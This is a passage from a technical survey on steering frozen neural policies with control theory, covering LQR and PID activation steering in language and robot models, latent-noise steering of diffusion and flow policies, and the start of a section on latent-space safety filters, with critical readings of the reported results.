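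An example with two layers and a single number as the activation shows the steps. Let $z_{k+1}=z_k+u_k$, with a starting error of 3 and a cost equal to the final error squared plus the two squared controls. The recursion starts with $S_2=1$, so $K_1=1/(1+1)=\tfrac12$ and $S_1=1-\tfrac12=\tfrac12$. One layer earlier, $K_0=\tfrac12/(1+\tfrac12)=\tfrac13$. The first control is then $-\tfrac13\times3=-1$, which leaves an error of 2, and the second is $-\tfrac12\times2=-1$, which leaves an error of 1. The total cost is $1+1+1=3$.

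If a disturbance adds 1 after the first layer, the error there is 3 instead of 2. The feedback rule then applies −1.5 and ends at 1.5, while a plan fixed in advance still applies −1 and ends at 2. The fixed plan can also overcorrect when the starting error is smaller. From a starting error of 1, its two pushes of −1 end at −1, while the feedback rule ends at one-third.

The final error isn't zero even without a disturbance, because the objective also penalizes corrections. Penalizing the final error 100 times as heavily would reduce it to about 0.015, with two controls of about −1.49. LQR is also a proportional rule in the sense of Nguyen and colleagues, since it multiplies the current error by a gain and has no integral term. A disturbance at every layer would still leave an error.

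Skifstad and colleagues apply this rule to the blocks of a language model, intervening on the activations of the last token. If $\phi_k$ is the frozen block, the steered update is $z_{k+1}=\phi_k(z_k)+u_k$, where $z_k$ now stands for the activations themselves. The matrix $B_k$ is therefore the identity, and $A_k$ is the block's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. They compute the difference of means $e_k$ between two sets of prompts, as for a steering vector, and let $v_k$ be the unit vector along it. The target strength, or setpoint, is $\beta_k^\ast=\lambda\lVert e_k\rVert$, where the user chooses $\lambda$. The correction is

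$$u_k=\left(\beta_k^\ast-v_k^\top z_k\right)K_kv_k .$$

The bracket is the measured shortfall in the feature's strength. The vector $K_kv_k$ does not depend on the prompt, so the designer can compute it beforehand. At run time, the method adds a steering vector whose coefficient changes at every layer. The steering vector's direction can differ from $v_k$, because the gain accounts for how later blocks stretch and rotate a change to the activations. The rule is only approximately optimal, since the recursion assumes feedback from the whole error but the controller measures only the part along $v_k$.

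Skifstad and colleagues also built a PID controller, which uses the measured shortfall without planning ahead, to test how much measuring helps on its own. They ran the methods on prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations.

| Model | Unsteered | PID vectors computed in advance | PID on the measured shortfall | LQR on the measured shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
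| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 | 3.52 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72 | – | 0.28 | 0.22 |

Measurement made a large difference only for Qwen-2.5-14B, where the vectors computed in advance did not work at all. Planning with the Jacobians brought a further reduction in the three smaller models, but in the largest, the two controllers that used measurements were about equal. Skifstad and colleagues describe the overall reduction as roughly 30-fold to more than 50-fold, but for the four models in the table it ranges from 17-fold to 43-fold. Some models also became less fluent.

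The score on questions designed to elicit common misconceptions was the percentage of answers judged truthful multiplied by the percentage judged informative. LQR raised Gemma-2-2B's score from 48.6% to 67.8%, while PID control acting on the measured shortfall raised it to 58.3%. For Llama-3-8B, LQR reached 63.6% and PID reached 63.0%, so planning through the layers added almost nothing.

### How nearly linear the layers are

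Transformer blocks are non-linear, so LQR relies on two assumptions. Near a given activation, the block must respond almost linearly to changes as large as the controller makes. The Jacobian must also stay about the same from prompt to prompt. Recomputing it and solving the recursion again for every token would be slow, so Skifstad and colleagues compute one set of gains around the average activations of the prompts with the wanted behaviour and reuse it.

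They tested the assumption about prompts on Gemma-2-2B by computing 50 Jacobians at each layer, each for a different input. They compared every pair of Jacobians by the output directions in which the block amplifies changes most, weighting each direction by its amplification. A score of 1 means the directions and weights match. Random matrices provided a baseline. With unrelated prompts, the scores reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but were lower in the middle. With prompts about the same concept, the middle layers scored around 0.5.

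This evidence for reusing the gains is weaker than the word "linear" suggests. In the middle layers, the Jacobians clearly differ even between similar prompts. The score also doesn't measure which input directions the block amplifies, so two Jacobians could score 1 while responding to different changes in the activations.

For the assumption about large changes, Skifstad and colleagues derive a bound on the tracking error. Let $\bar z_k$ be the activation around which they linearise, and $\delta$ a deviation from it. The part of the block's response that the linear model misses is

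$$\rho_k(\delta)=\phi_k(\bar z_k+\delta)-\phi_k(\bar z_k)-A_k\delta,\qquad \lVert \rho_k(\delta)\rVert\le\tfrac12L_k\lVert\delta\rVert^2 .$$

Doubling the deviation can thus quadruple the linear model's error. Each error passes through the later layers, where the controller may shrink it. The total stays small if the controlled layers shrink errors faster than the linear model creates them. In ten test runs, the measured error stayed below the bound at every layer. But Skifstad and colleagues estimated the constants $L_k$ from the largest values in a sample of runs, so the error on an unusual prompt could exceed the bound.

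### WA-LQR for robot policies

Hong and colleagues adapted the method to the world action models described earlier, which predict future images along with a robot's actions. Their main test model, Cosmos-Policy, refines random noise in five passes, each through 28 transformer blocks. Their version, WA-LQR, solves a separate control problem over the blocks of each pass. As in the language experiments, it needs no model of friction or contact, because the planned sequence is entirely inside the network.

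The activations are too large for a full Jacobian to be practical. Hong and colleagues therefore collect differences between the activations of good and bad runs and find 64 perpendicular directions that capture most of their variation. If the rows of $P_l$ are these directions at block $l$, the reduced activation is $z_l=P_lx_l$, and the reduced dynamics have the matrix

$$\tilde A_l=P_{l+1}A_lP_l^\top .$$

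The matrix $\tilde A_l$ is only 64 by 64. To compute one column, software uses automatic differentiation to find how the block's output changes as its input moves slightly along one of the 64 directions, which is a Jacobian-vector product. It then projects that change onto the next block's 64 directions. Repeating this for all 64 input directions gives $\tilde A_l$ without forming the full matrix $A_l$.

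The setpoint and correction have the same form as in the language-model version, with strengths measured in the reduced space. Since the model predicts a chunk of future actions at once, Hong and colleagues increase the penalty on control exponentially along the chunk, up to a ceiling. Steering is therefore strongest for the earliest actions and fades to almost nothing for later ones.

Hong and colleagues' tests of linearity were encouraging but not strict. They disturbed the activations at random and compared the next block's actual output with the linear prediction. The two vectors had nearly the same direction and length. However, both contain the undisturbed output, which will dominate the comparison if the disturbance is small. Comparing only the changes would test the linear model more directly. In a separate check on 25 inputs from five tasks, the reduced Jacobians amplified similar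 input directions. This matters because they compute the matrices and setpoints on one task and reuse them on others. The language-model study did not include this check.

An experiment on LIBERO-10, under the same disturbances as the separability test, compared WA-LQR with a fixed steering vector and with a prompt that splits the instruction into subtasks. The table gives average task success in per cent.

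| Model and disturbance | No steering | Prompt | Fixed vector | WA-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy, camera | 46.0 | 46.7 | 49.3 | 59.3 |
| Cosmos-Policy, gripper | 61.3 | 60.7 | 63.3 | 72.7 |
| Cosmos-Policy, image noise | 26.7 | 0.7 | 67.3 | 58.7 |
| DiT4DiT, gripper | 65.7 | – | 65.8 | 71.7 |
| DiT4DiT, image noise | 15.6 | – | 43.3 | 48.9 |
| LingBot-VA, camera | 48.0 | – | 41.0 | 51.0 |
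| LingBot-VA, gripper | 72.0 | – | 72.0 | 75.0 |
| LingBot-VA, image noise | 59.0 | – | 38.0 | 56.0 |

Hong and colleagues report improvements of "up to 41%", which matches the 40.6 percentage points that the fixed vector gained on Cosmos-Policy with noisy images. WA-LQR's best average gains, also with noisy images, were about 32 points on Cosmos-Policy and 33 on DiT4DiT. With a displaced camera or gripper, it gained between 6 and 13 points on both models.

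For Cosmos-Policy, WA-LQR beat the fixed vector by about ten points with a displaced camera and nine with a displaced gripper. Each average comes from 150 episodes and has a standard error of about four points, so these results favour feedback but are not conclusive. With noisy images, the fixed vector did better by almost nine points. Hong and colleagues suggest that a simple push is enough there because noisy and clean images produce clearly separate activations. The fixed vector's strength was also well chosen, and their sweep of strengths showed that a moderate increase would have ruined its performance.

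Steering failed on LingBot-VA, where the good and bad activations had shown little separation. WA-LQR changed average success by three points in either direction, which is within the margin of error, and moving the intervention from the action module to the video module did not help. Feedback did limit the damage with noisy images, where the fixed vector lowered success by 21 points and WA-LQR lowered it by three. The test was perhaps a little unfair, because LingBot-VA's tasks formed no natural groups and Hong and colleagues reused the groups from Cosmos-Policy.

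### Feedback from one step of an episode to the next

The layer loop is most useful in deep networks. The lunar-lander policies have only two hidden layers, so a controller could correct the first, measure the second and correct once more before the network output its action. Over an episode, however, the controller can use feedback hundreds of times, even with a small policy. It can also measure quantities that no single decision determines, such as speed.

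In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) used feedback control to steer the activations of models that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. They mainly used OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on robot demonstrations, with a separate fine-tuned version for each of four LIBERO task suites.

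Inside each transformer block, a feed-forward layer adds up contributions $m_iv_i$, where $m_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $v_i$ is a fixed vector. Babu and colleagues looked for neurons whose vectors make words such as "up" or "forward" more likely, removed those with mixed meanings by hand, and kept ten. Static steering sets all ten activations to one constant throughout the episode. Their closed-loop method, CTRL-STEER, instead measures a concept $c^t$, such as the height or speed of the robot's hand, at each step $t$. It then computes the error $e^t=c^\ast-c^t$ from a target $c^\ast$ and sets the activations to

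$$\alpha^t=K_Pe^t+K_I\sum_{\tau=0}^{t}e^\tau+K_D\left(e^t-e^{t-1}\right),$$

limited to values between 0 and 20. This is the same PID rule as before, but its sum runs over moments in the episode instead of layers, and its error comes from the robot's actual motion.

A second controller is a small policy trained with PPO while OpenVLA stayed frozen. It sets each of the ten activations separately, based on their current values, their latest changes, the previous setting and the time elapsed. The training reward combines height or speed with task success, but the controller does not receive the measured height or speed as an input. Babu and colleagues trained a separate controller for each task, starting from the PID controller's outputs.

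The table weights the four suites equally in its averages. The height measure sums the hand's height above a threshold over time. The speed measure covers only movement faster than 20 cm/s and gives the excess in cm/s.

| Steering | Height measure | Task success when steering height | Speed measure | Task success when steering speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 71.4% | 3.0 | 71.4% |
| Constant 5 | 91.5 | 70.8% | 3.0 | 71.6% |
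| Constant 10 | 101.6 | 71.3% | 3.0 | 57.9% |
| Constant 20 | 106.7 | 27.4% | 4.2 | 1.9% |
| PID | 97.7 | 71.0% | 3.0 | 72.5% |
| PPO controller | 96.1 | 73.9% | 3.0 | 76.1% |

Babu and colleagues conclude that closed-loop control gives a better balance between steering and task success, but the averages support only the claim about task success. Neither controller noticeably raised the hand or made it faster, and a constant of 10 raised the height measure more than PID did without reducing task success. The PPO controller may have succeeded more often because it was rewarded for completing the same tasks on which they tested it.

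Babu and colleagues set the height target at twice the hand's starting height and the speed target at 30 cm/s, both beyond anything the unsteered robot reached. This makes the feedback itself hard to judge, because if the controller never reaches its target, we can't tell whether it would settle there. The strength of the PID steering is also unclear from the published gains. At the usual average speed of about 14 cm/s, the error is 16 cm/s, and with $K_P=4$ the proportional term alone would be 64, well above the cap of 20. Since constant steering at 20 almost always failed and PID steering did not, the controller presumably measured speed in other units and applied much weaker steering.

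Both controllers did better on simulated pick-and-place tasks from BridgeData V2, another robot dataset. PID raised OpenVLA's average speed from 16.9 to 18.9 cm/s and its task success from 40% to 46%, while the PPO controller raised them to 21.4 cm/s and 49%. Strong constant steering, at 20, reached 25.2 cm/s but succeeded in only 15% of episodes. The height measure rose from 39 to 47 with PID and 48 with the PPO controller, again with higher task success.

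The height measure is a total over the whole episode, so it can grow when the episode lasts longer, even if the hand is no higher. In a test on X-VLA, a different model, the PPO controller raised the measure from 162 to 400 with success at about 60%, yet the hand's average height fell slightly.

### Reading a feature and correcting it minimally

Speed and height are easy to measure while the robot moves, but other features, such as which part of an object it will grasp, become visible only when it is too late to change them. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) predict such features from hidden activations and correct the activations before the robot acts.

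Buurmeijer and colleagues define two properties of a feature. A feature is observable at a layer if one function of the activations there gives the feature's correct value for every input in a chosen collection. It is controllable to a target set if one rule for changing the activations brings the robot's behaviour into that set for every such input. A feature can be observable without being controllable, since the activations may predict a grasp without influencing it. In practice, neither property holds perfectly, so the researchers measure how accurate a predictor is and how often an intervention succeeds.

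Their predictor, or observer, is a linear probe, $\hat\xi=W^\top x+b$, where $x$ is the average activation over all tokens. If the prediction falls outside a target interval, the controller makes the smallest change that brings it to the nearest edge. For a prediction above the upper limit $\xi_{\max}$, that change is

$$u=(\xi_{\max}-\hat\xi)\,\frac{W}{\lVert W\rVert^2}.$$

Suppose $W=(3,4)$, $b=0$ and $x=(2,1)$. The prediction is then 10. If the upper limit is 5, the formula gives $u=-5\,(3,4)/25=(-0.6,-0.8)$. The new activation is $(1.4,0.2)$, which gives a prediction of 5. The controller adds the same $u$ to every token, and does nothing when the prediction is inside the interval. Unlike LQR, it does not account for how later layers will transform the change. It also moves activations along a probe's direction, which can be poor for steering even when the probe detects the behaviour well.

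The correction guarantees only that the probe's prediction meets the limit. Buurmeijer and colleagues therefore tested behaviour separately, using frozen versions of π0.5, a vision-language-action model trained on demonstrations. They first limited how high the robot could lift an object in simulation, running 100 episodes per method. The steered policy met the limits far more often than the unmodified one and kept task success high. But clipping the robot's motion commands also worked well, so there is little reason to edit hidden activations for a simple geometric limit. Drawing 100 candidate actions and choosing an acceptable one met the limits in less than 10% of episodes. It also increased computing time by 583%, whereas the activation controller increased it by about 1%.

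The other features have no obvious counterpart in the motion commands. In simulation, the robot had to pick up a wine bottle, preferably by its base. On a real robot arm, it had to lift a mug of coffee by the handle, because gripping the rim puts a finger in the coffee. Two more hardware tasks offered a choice between a banana and an unsafe metal fork for a blender, and between a glass bowl and an unsafe plastic one for an oven. The table gives the percentage of episodes with the preferred behaviour, from 100 episodes per method for the bottle and 50 for each hardware task.

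| Method | Bottle by the base | Mug by the handle | Banana for the blender | Glass bowl for the oven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified policy | 28 | 14 | 52 | 48 |
| Changed prompt | 40 | 46 | 40 | 62 |
| Constant neuron activations | 3 | 38 | 64 | 94 |
| Linear controller | 73 | 74 | 100 | 100 |

Every method successfully grasped the mug, so the controller changed how the robot grasped it without making the grasp fail. Every method also successfully handled the object it had selected in the blender and oven tasks, but Buurmeijer and colleagues did not test whether the robot could finish putting the banana in the blender or the bowl in the oven. With fifty correct choices out of fifty, the true error rate could still be almost 6% at the 95% confidence level. Buurmeijer and colleagues state that the method does not guarantee safety.

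These are the clearest demonstrations of activation feedback on a physical robot, and they needed little data. The researchers fitted the observers to 50 episodes of the unmodified policy performing the same task. For the mug, only seven of those episodes contained the preferred grasp. The tests don't show whether an observer trained on one mug or kitchen would work with another. The controller also didn't change the part of π0.5 that turns random noise into motor commands, so the robot's actions still depended on that noise.

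## Optimising the latent input of a generative policy

Feedback control of hidden activations requires modifying them while the network runs. A generative policy is easier to intervene on because a controller can set its latent input from outside the network.

### From noise to action

To train a diffusion policy, developers add random noise to demonstrated actions and teach a network to remove it. At run time, the policy starts from a vector $w$ of pure noise and removes a little at a time until an action remains. A flow policy learns a velocity $v$ instead, and moves the noise towards an action in $K$ small steps:

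$$x_0=w,\qquad x_{k+1}=x_k+\tfrac1K\,v\!\left(x_k,\tfrac kK,s\right),\qquad a=x_K .$$

The policy uses the state $s$ at every sampling step, so the same initial noise $w$ leads to different actions in different states. Some diffusion policies also add fresh noise during sampling. Steering works best with a sampler that adds none, because $w$ then fully determines the action in a given state. The frozen policy is then a function $a=D(s,w)$, called the decoder.

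Suppose half the demonstrators passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right. Random values of $w$ reproduce this mixture because some lead to a left turn and others to a right turn. If something now blocks the left passage, a steering method only has to supply values of $w$ that lead to a right turn.

### The noise as the action

Let $P(s'\mid s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and let $r(s,a)$ be the reward. Because Wagenmaker and colleagues treat the frozen policy as part of the environment, the agent's action is now $w$:

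$$P^{W}(s'\mid s,w)=P\bigl(s'\mid s,D(s,w)\bigr),\qquad r^{W}(s,w)=r\bigl(s,D(s,w)\bigr).$$

The states stay the same. The task is to find a steering policy $\mu$, which supplies $w=\mu(s)$, that earns the highest total reward.

The lander study used a numerical solver and equations of motion to compute one fixed sequence of actions from one starting state. Here, reinforcement learning produces a closed-loop rule that covers every state. This requires no equations of motion, but it does require a reward and either new trials or recorded data. The rule is itself a policy, so these methods avoid retraining the original policy but still train a second one, which is usually much smaller. To steer the 3.3-billion-parameter π0 on a real robot, for example, Wagenmaker and colleagues trained a three-layer network with a small image encoder.

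### What a frozen decoder can and cannot reach

A decoder with one latent number shows what steering gains and loses by leaving the weights alone. Let the decoder be $a=2\tanh(z)$, let the desired action be 3, and let the cost be $(3-a)^2$. The function $\tanh$ stays between −1 and 1, so the action stays between −2 and 2, and no $z$ produces 3. An optimiser will still keep raising $z$, because every increase brings the action slightly closer:

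| $z$ | Action | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 1.52 | 2.18 |
| 2 | 1.93 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 1.99 | 1.02 |
| No limit | Approaches 2 | Approaches 1 |

Capping $z$ at 2 limits the action to about 1.93, at most 0.07 less than the search could reach without the cap. The cap matters because a real decoder is a network trained on $z$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, which exceeds 2 in size less than 5% of the time and exceeds 5 less than once in a million draws. Nobody knows what such a network will output at $z=50$. Wagenmaker and colleagues therefore cap the size of each entry of $w$, usually at a value between 1 and 3 when the robot learns from new trials, and between 0.5 and 1.5 when it learns only from recorded data.

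The frozen decoder thus prevents a badly trained steering policy from commanding an action of 3, but it also rules out 3 when the task requires it. Fine-tuning could change the decoder's weight from 2 to 3.2, after which $z\approx1.72$ would produce 3. The frozen decoder also offers no protection against dangerous actions within its range. If an action of 1.5 is dangerous in some state, the steering policy can still select it with $z\approx0.97$.

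### DSRL

Wagenmaker and colleagues call their method diffusion steering via reinforcement learning (DSRL). Its simplest form applies soft actor-critic directly to the new problem. A critic $Q^W(s,w)$ learns to estimate the future reward after supplying $w$ in state $s$, and the steering policy learns to choose inputs for which this estimate is high.

This wastes information, because many latent inputs produce almost the same action. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ both make the robot move left at the same speed, one trial should be enough to evaluate both. Wagenmaker and colleagues therefore developed a version with two critics, which repeats these steps:

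1. An action critic $Q^A(s,a)$ learns from recorded transitions. Its estimate moves towards $r+\gamma Q^A(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the steered policy's action in the next state and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards.
2. The computer draws random latent inputs, decodes them, and trains the latent critic so that $Q^W(s,w)\approx Q^A(s,D(s,w))$.
3. The steering policy changes to increase $Q^W(s,\mu(s))$.

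Running the decoder takes computation but no robot time, so the latent critic can learn about inputs that the robot has never tried. On a simulated insertion task, the simple version needed about twice as many samples as the two-critic version. The two-critic version can also use recordings that contain actions but no latent inputs. But its second step draws $w$ from the normal distribution, so the latent critic has to extrapolate to unusually large inputs, which is another reason for the cap.

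DSRL can treat the decoder as a black box, but the real-robot experiments used some of the base policy's internals. With π0, the steering policy also received 2,048 of the model's internal activations, and with another base policy it reused the trained image encoder. In the π0 simulations, the steering policy had its own encoder, which it would also need if only the model's actions were available.

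For the main simulated tests, Wagenmaker and colleagues started with diffusion policies trained by imitation on four manipulation tasks from the Robomimic benchmark and three locomotion tasks. They compared DSRL with five other ways of applying reinforcement learning to diffusion policies, including DPPO, which fine-tunes the later denoising steps with PPO. DSRL reached close to the best possible performance on every task with at least five to ten times fewer samples.

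π0 posed a problem of scale, since it produces 50 actions of 32 numbers at once and therefore takes 1,600 random numbers. Wagenmaker and colleagues had the steering policy choose only 32 and repeated them 50 times. On a simulated pick-and-place task that was missing from π0's fine-tuning data, success rose from about 20% to nearly 100% after some 10,000 steps. Two methods that correct or select π0's actions after it has generated them brought no significant improvement.

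On real robots, DSRL learned from between 40 and 150 episodes per task. The base policies had all learned from demonstrations:

| Task | Training episodes | Frozen policy | Steered policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cube in a bowl | About 40 | 2/10 | 9/10 |
| Turn on a toaster (π0) | 80 | 5/20 | 18/20 |
| Put a spoon on a plate (π0) | 65 | 15/20 | 19/20 |

The gain with the spoon could easily be chance, but the other two gains are too large for that. RLPD, a standard method that trains a new policy from demonstrations and trials, never succeeded with the cube, even when a person intervened to correct it. On three further tasks, DSRL also improved a policy trained on a large and varied robot dataset, with 100 to 150 episodes per task.

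Without new trials, DSRL's results were mixed. On ten tasks from OGBench, a simulated benchmark for learning from recorded data, it had the highest average success on four and scored 0% on two. It had an advantage in this comparison because it used ten critics and the competing methods used two.

### Sending gradients through the policy

Learning from recordings alone exposes a weakness in the latent critic. A critic can estimate values fairly accurately and still slope in the wrong direction, and the steering policy follows the slope. *Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies* illustrates this with a two-dimensional example, in which the two slopes disagree most near the edges of the data. The method removes the latent critic and computes the slope through the decoder:

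$$\frac{\partial Q^A(s,D(s,w))}{\partial w}=\left(\frac{\partial D}{\partial w}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial Q^A}{\partial a}.$$

In the $\tanh$ example, with $Q^A=-(3-a)^2$, this slope is 12 at $z=0$, about 0.3 at $z=2$ and less than 0.001 at $z=5$. It is always positive, so it never moves the optimiser back towards smaller $z$.

Latent Policy Steering uses MeanFlow, a generative model that learns the average velocity over the whole path and produces an action in one step. This avoids sending gradients through every step of an ordinary flow policy. The method trains the MeanFlow model alongside the steering policy.

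Latent Policy Steering also replaces the cap with a fixed length of exactly $\sqrt d$, during both training and steering, so the steering policy chooses only a direction. A vector of $d$ independent standard normal numbers nearly always has a length close to $\sqrt d$ when $d$ is large. In the robot experiments, which use five actions of seven numbers each, this length is about 5.9. On five groups of OGBench tasks, Latent Policy Steering and a reimplementation of DSRL averaged between 0% and 14% success per group with ordinary normal inputs, and between 27% and 100% with fixed-length inputs. Squashing each latent number with $2\tanh$ also worked worse than fixing the length, because the steering policy often got stuck near the limit, where the slope approaches zero.

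The two methods performed about equally on most of these simulated tasks. The largest difference was on moving two cubes, where Latent Policy Steering reached 64% and DSRL 56%. A real robot arm separated them more clearly. Each policy learned from 50 demonstrations per task, without practice on the robot, and then made 20 attempts:

| Task | Imitation, ordinary flow policy | Imitation, one-step policy | DSRL | Latent Policy Steering |
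|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an eggplant in a bin | 9 | 5 | 13 | 16 |
| Pick and place carrots | 14 | 12 | 13 | 17 |
| Plug in a bulb | 1 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Refill tape | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| All 80 attempts | 25 | 23 | 28 | 45 |

All the demonstrations succeeded, but they included hesitations and pauses, which the imitation policies copied. For example, the policies sometimes froze while lining up the bulb. Steering towards higher-value actions made such failures less frequent.

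Latent Policy Steering's overall lead over DSRL is unlikely to be chance, but the comparison did not let DSRL learn from new trials, which is its main strength. In a separate test on inserting a pen, both methods practised on the robot, and Latent Policy Steering was ahead within 5,000 steps. That test covered only one task, and both methods had first trained on recorded data.

### Limiting how far the noise may move

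DSRL replaces the random input entirely, so a policy that once had several ways of doing a task may be left with one. Simsir and Oguz (2026), in *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering*, keep the random draw $\epsilon$ and learn a shift to add to it:

$$w=\epsilon+\Delta(s,\epsilon),\qquad \text{average of }\lVert\Delta(s,\epsilon)\rVert^2\le\delta .$$

The limit $\delta$ controls how far the input distribution can move from the one used in training. The usual measure of this difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which equals exactly $\tfrac12\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ for a standard normal distribution shifted by a constant $\Delta$. Simsir and Oguz use the same expression as an approximation for shifts that vary.

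Their method, LP-DS, enforces the limit by penalising large shifts with an adjustable weight $\alpha$. The steering network maximises $Q^W(s,w)-\alpha(\lVert\Delta\rVert^2-\delta)$. The weight rises when the average squared shift exceeds $\delta$ and falls when the average is below $\delta$, but it never goes below zero. Simsir and Oguz mostly set $\delta=0.35$, which allows a constant shift of about 0.59. In the $\tanh$ example, a shift of that size would move a draw of 0 to an action of about 1.06, well short of the 1.93 that the cap allows. But because the limit applies to an average, the network can make larger shifts in some states if it makes smaller ones elsewhere.

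Simsir and Oguz tested LP-DS on simulated manipulation, locomotion and robot-hand tasks, with base policies trained by imitation. It outperformed DSRL, DPPO and two other methods on most of them. On a two-legged walking task, it reached a return of about 5,000, compared with about 4,000 for the best competitor. They also show that DSRL's performance on a running task declines as its latent inputs grow, but they allowed the latent vector a norm of up to 100. Wagenmaker and colleagues had capped each entry at 1.5 on the same task, so the decline is stronger evidence that a loose cap is harmful than that DSRL is flawed.

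Freezing a policy's weights doesn't preserve its range of behaviour if the steering policy keeps choosing similar inputs. In a toy problem with four equally good goals, the frozen policy visited all four, but DSRL soon visited only one. LP-DS kept several goals with $\delta$ at 0.01 or 0.05 but settled on one at 0.1. In an obstacle course, it took a narrower range of routes at 0.3. Both 0.1 and 0.3 are below the 0.35 used in most of the benchmarks, so the settings that produced the best scores may not preserve much variety, although a given $\delta$ can have different effects in different tasks. On a pen-turning task, LP-DS kept its actions more varied than DSRL's, but DPPO, which changes the weights, kept them more varied still.

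LP-DS also worked on a real robot arm after learning its shifts in a matching simulation. It raised successful cube placements from 18 to 33 out of 40 attempts, and successful mug hangings from 11 to 17 out of 20. Simsir and Oguz did not run DSRL on the robot.

### Steering a policy trained by reward

All the base policies so far learned from demonstrations. *Steering Generative Reinforcement Learning into Stable Robotic Controller* starts instead from a flow policy trained from scratch by GenPO, a version of PPO for generative policies. Random latent inputs help such a policy explore during training, but they make a deployed robot's movements inconsistent. The steering method, SteerGenPO, uses PPO to learn which latent input to supply, and subtracts $\lambda\lVert z\rVert^2$ from the reward to discourage extreme inputs. In the $\tanh$ example, a penalty with $\lambda=0.1$ would stop the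 search at $z\approx1.9$ even without a cap on $z$.

SteerGenPO improved on the GenPO policies' final returns by between 2% and 17% on six simulated robot tasks. A further test shows where the improvement came from. It used one frozen policy per task and changed only the source of the latent input:

| Task | Random input | Input fixed at zero | Learned input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 160.9 | 171.9 | 179.3 |
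| Humanoid | 119.9 | 192.8 | 206.5 |
| Franka arm | 154.2 | 155.6 | 157.5 |
| ANYmal-D | 19.4 | 23.2 | 23.6 |
| Unitree Go2 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 27.2 |
| Unitree H1 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 29.6 |

On every task except the Franka arm, most of the gain came from removing the randomness, which requires no second policy. The learned input raised the return by between 0.5% and 7% compared with a zero input. Steering may have little to improve in a policy trained by reward, because training has already pushed its typical actions towards high reward.

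The second policy was not small here either, with hidden layers at least as wide as the base policy's. The experiments didn't compare steering with training the base policy for longer, so they don't show that steering was the best use of the extra computation. The steered policy walked forward steadily on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, but this was a demonstration without measurements.

### The case for changing the whole policy

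Full fine-tuning is difficult without an enormous number of trials. Patil and colleagues address this in OGPO by separating robot trials, which are hard to collect, from the generation of candidate actions, which takes only computation.

Like DSRL, OGPO trains a critic on all the recorded robot experience. It then treats action generation as a separate, short decision problem, in which each step refines the candidate action and the reward is the critic's score of the final action. For each recorded state, the policy generates a group of candidates, and PPO makes those with above-average scores more likely. The update changes every generation step without sending gradients through the chain of steps or the critic.

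To keep this update from exploiting the critic's mistakes, Patil and colleagues recommend training several critics and changing the policy only where they agree. If two critics rate a candidate 0.4 and 0.1 above average, the update uses 0.1. If one rates it above average and the other below, the update ignores it. This was especially important when the critics used camera images as input, where the plain version of OGPO failed.

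Starting from the same imitation-trained policies, OGPO did better than DSRL on the kitchen and high-precision tasks. DSRL was also sensitive to its settings, and on some tasks its performance collapsed despite heavy tuning. Adding a learned correction to the final action improved DSRL on one insertion task, but it still fell short of OGPO. OGPO reached the same success rates as DPPO about ten times faster on two Robomimic tasks. Wagenmaker and colleagues claim a similar advantage over DPPO for DSRL, so this comparison doesn't settle whether OGPO or DSRL is more efficient. Patil and colleagues report that OGPO needed fewer samples than DSRL did in its published results on the tasks the two studies share.

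Some of the evidence against steering may be specific to DSRL. Patil and colleagues blame the fixed later steps of generation for its trouble with robot-hand tasks. But LP-DS also leaves those steps fixed, and Simsir and Oguz found it had the best overall results on tasks from the same robot-hand benchmark, ahead of DPPO. Patil and colleagues also report that DSRL failed to learn from images without the original demonstrations. Wagenmaker and colleagues, however, steered camera-based policies on real robots after seeding the training data with 10 or 20 episodes of the frozen policy. The studies used different base policies and settings, so these results don't directly contradict each other.

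Training a steering policy takes less GPU memory than fine-tuning the model it steers. Wagenmaker and colleagues trained the steering policy for π0 on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory, while π0 itself ran on a remote server. According to π0's developers, fine-tuning the model takes at least 22.5 GB to train a small set of added weights and 70 GB to train all of its weights.

Wagenmaker and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clear way to predict how much steering can improve a given policy. A designer could at least take a state in which the policy usually fails, draw a few hundred latent inputs and inspect the resulting actions. In the $\tanh$ example, every action would fall below 2, and the designer would know to change the weights. The check is less informative when success depends on a long series of actions, because each action may look reasonable on its own.

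## Overriding a policy with a safety filter computed in a learned latent space

A safety filter has to predict what the environment will do next, because an action that looks reasonable on its own can still lead to a failure several steps later. In the lunar-lander study, the optimiser made its predictions from the lander's equations of motion. Nobody has usable equations for an open bag of sweets in a robot's gripper, so researchers use a world model learned from recordings instead. Its encoder compresses camera images and joint readings into a latent vector $z$, and its transition model predicts the next latent vector from $z$ and an action.

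The filter works in the latent space of a world model rather than that of the policy. All it needs from the policy is a proposed action, so the same filter can supervise a policy trained by reward or imitation, or a person at the controls. But the latent vectors represent the robot and its surroundings, and may not reveal the policy's behavioural modes. The controller must also avoid a set of failures instead of reaching a target.

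### Reachability analysis

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis is a method from control theory for finding the states from which failure is unavoidable. The designer supplies a margin function $l$, which is negative in states that count as failures and positive elsewhere. For a car, it could be the distance to the edge of the nearest obstacle. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) defines the value of a state as the worst future margin under the best policy:

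$$V(s)=\sup_\pi\,\inf_{t\ge0}\,l(s_t).$$

A negative value means that every course of action ends in failure. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so a good stretch can make up for a crash. Here one negative margin makes the whole future negative. The value satisfies a Bellman equation, which relates each state to the states that can follow it:

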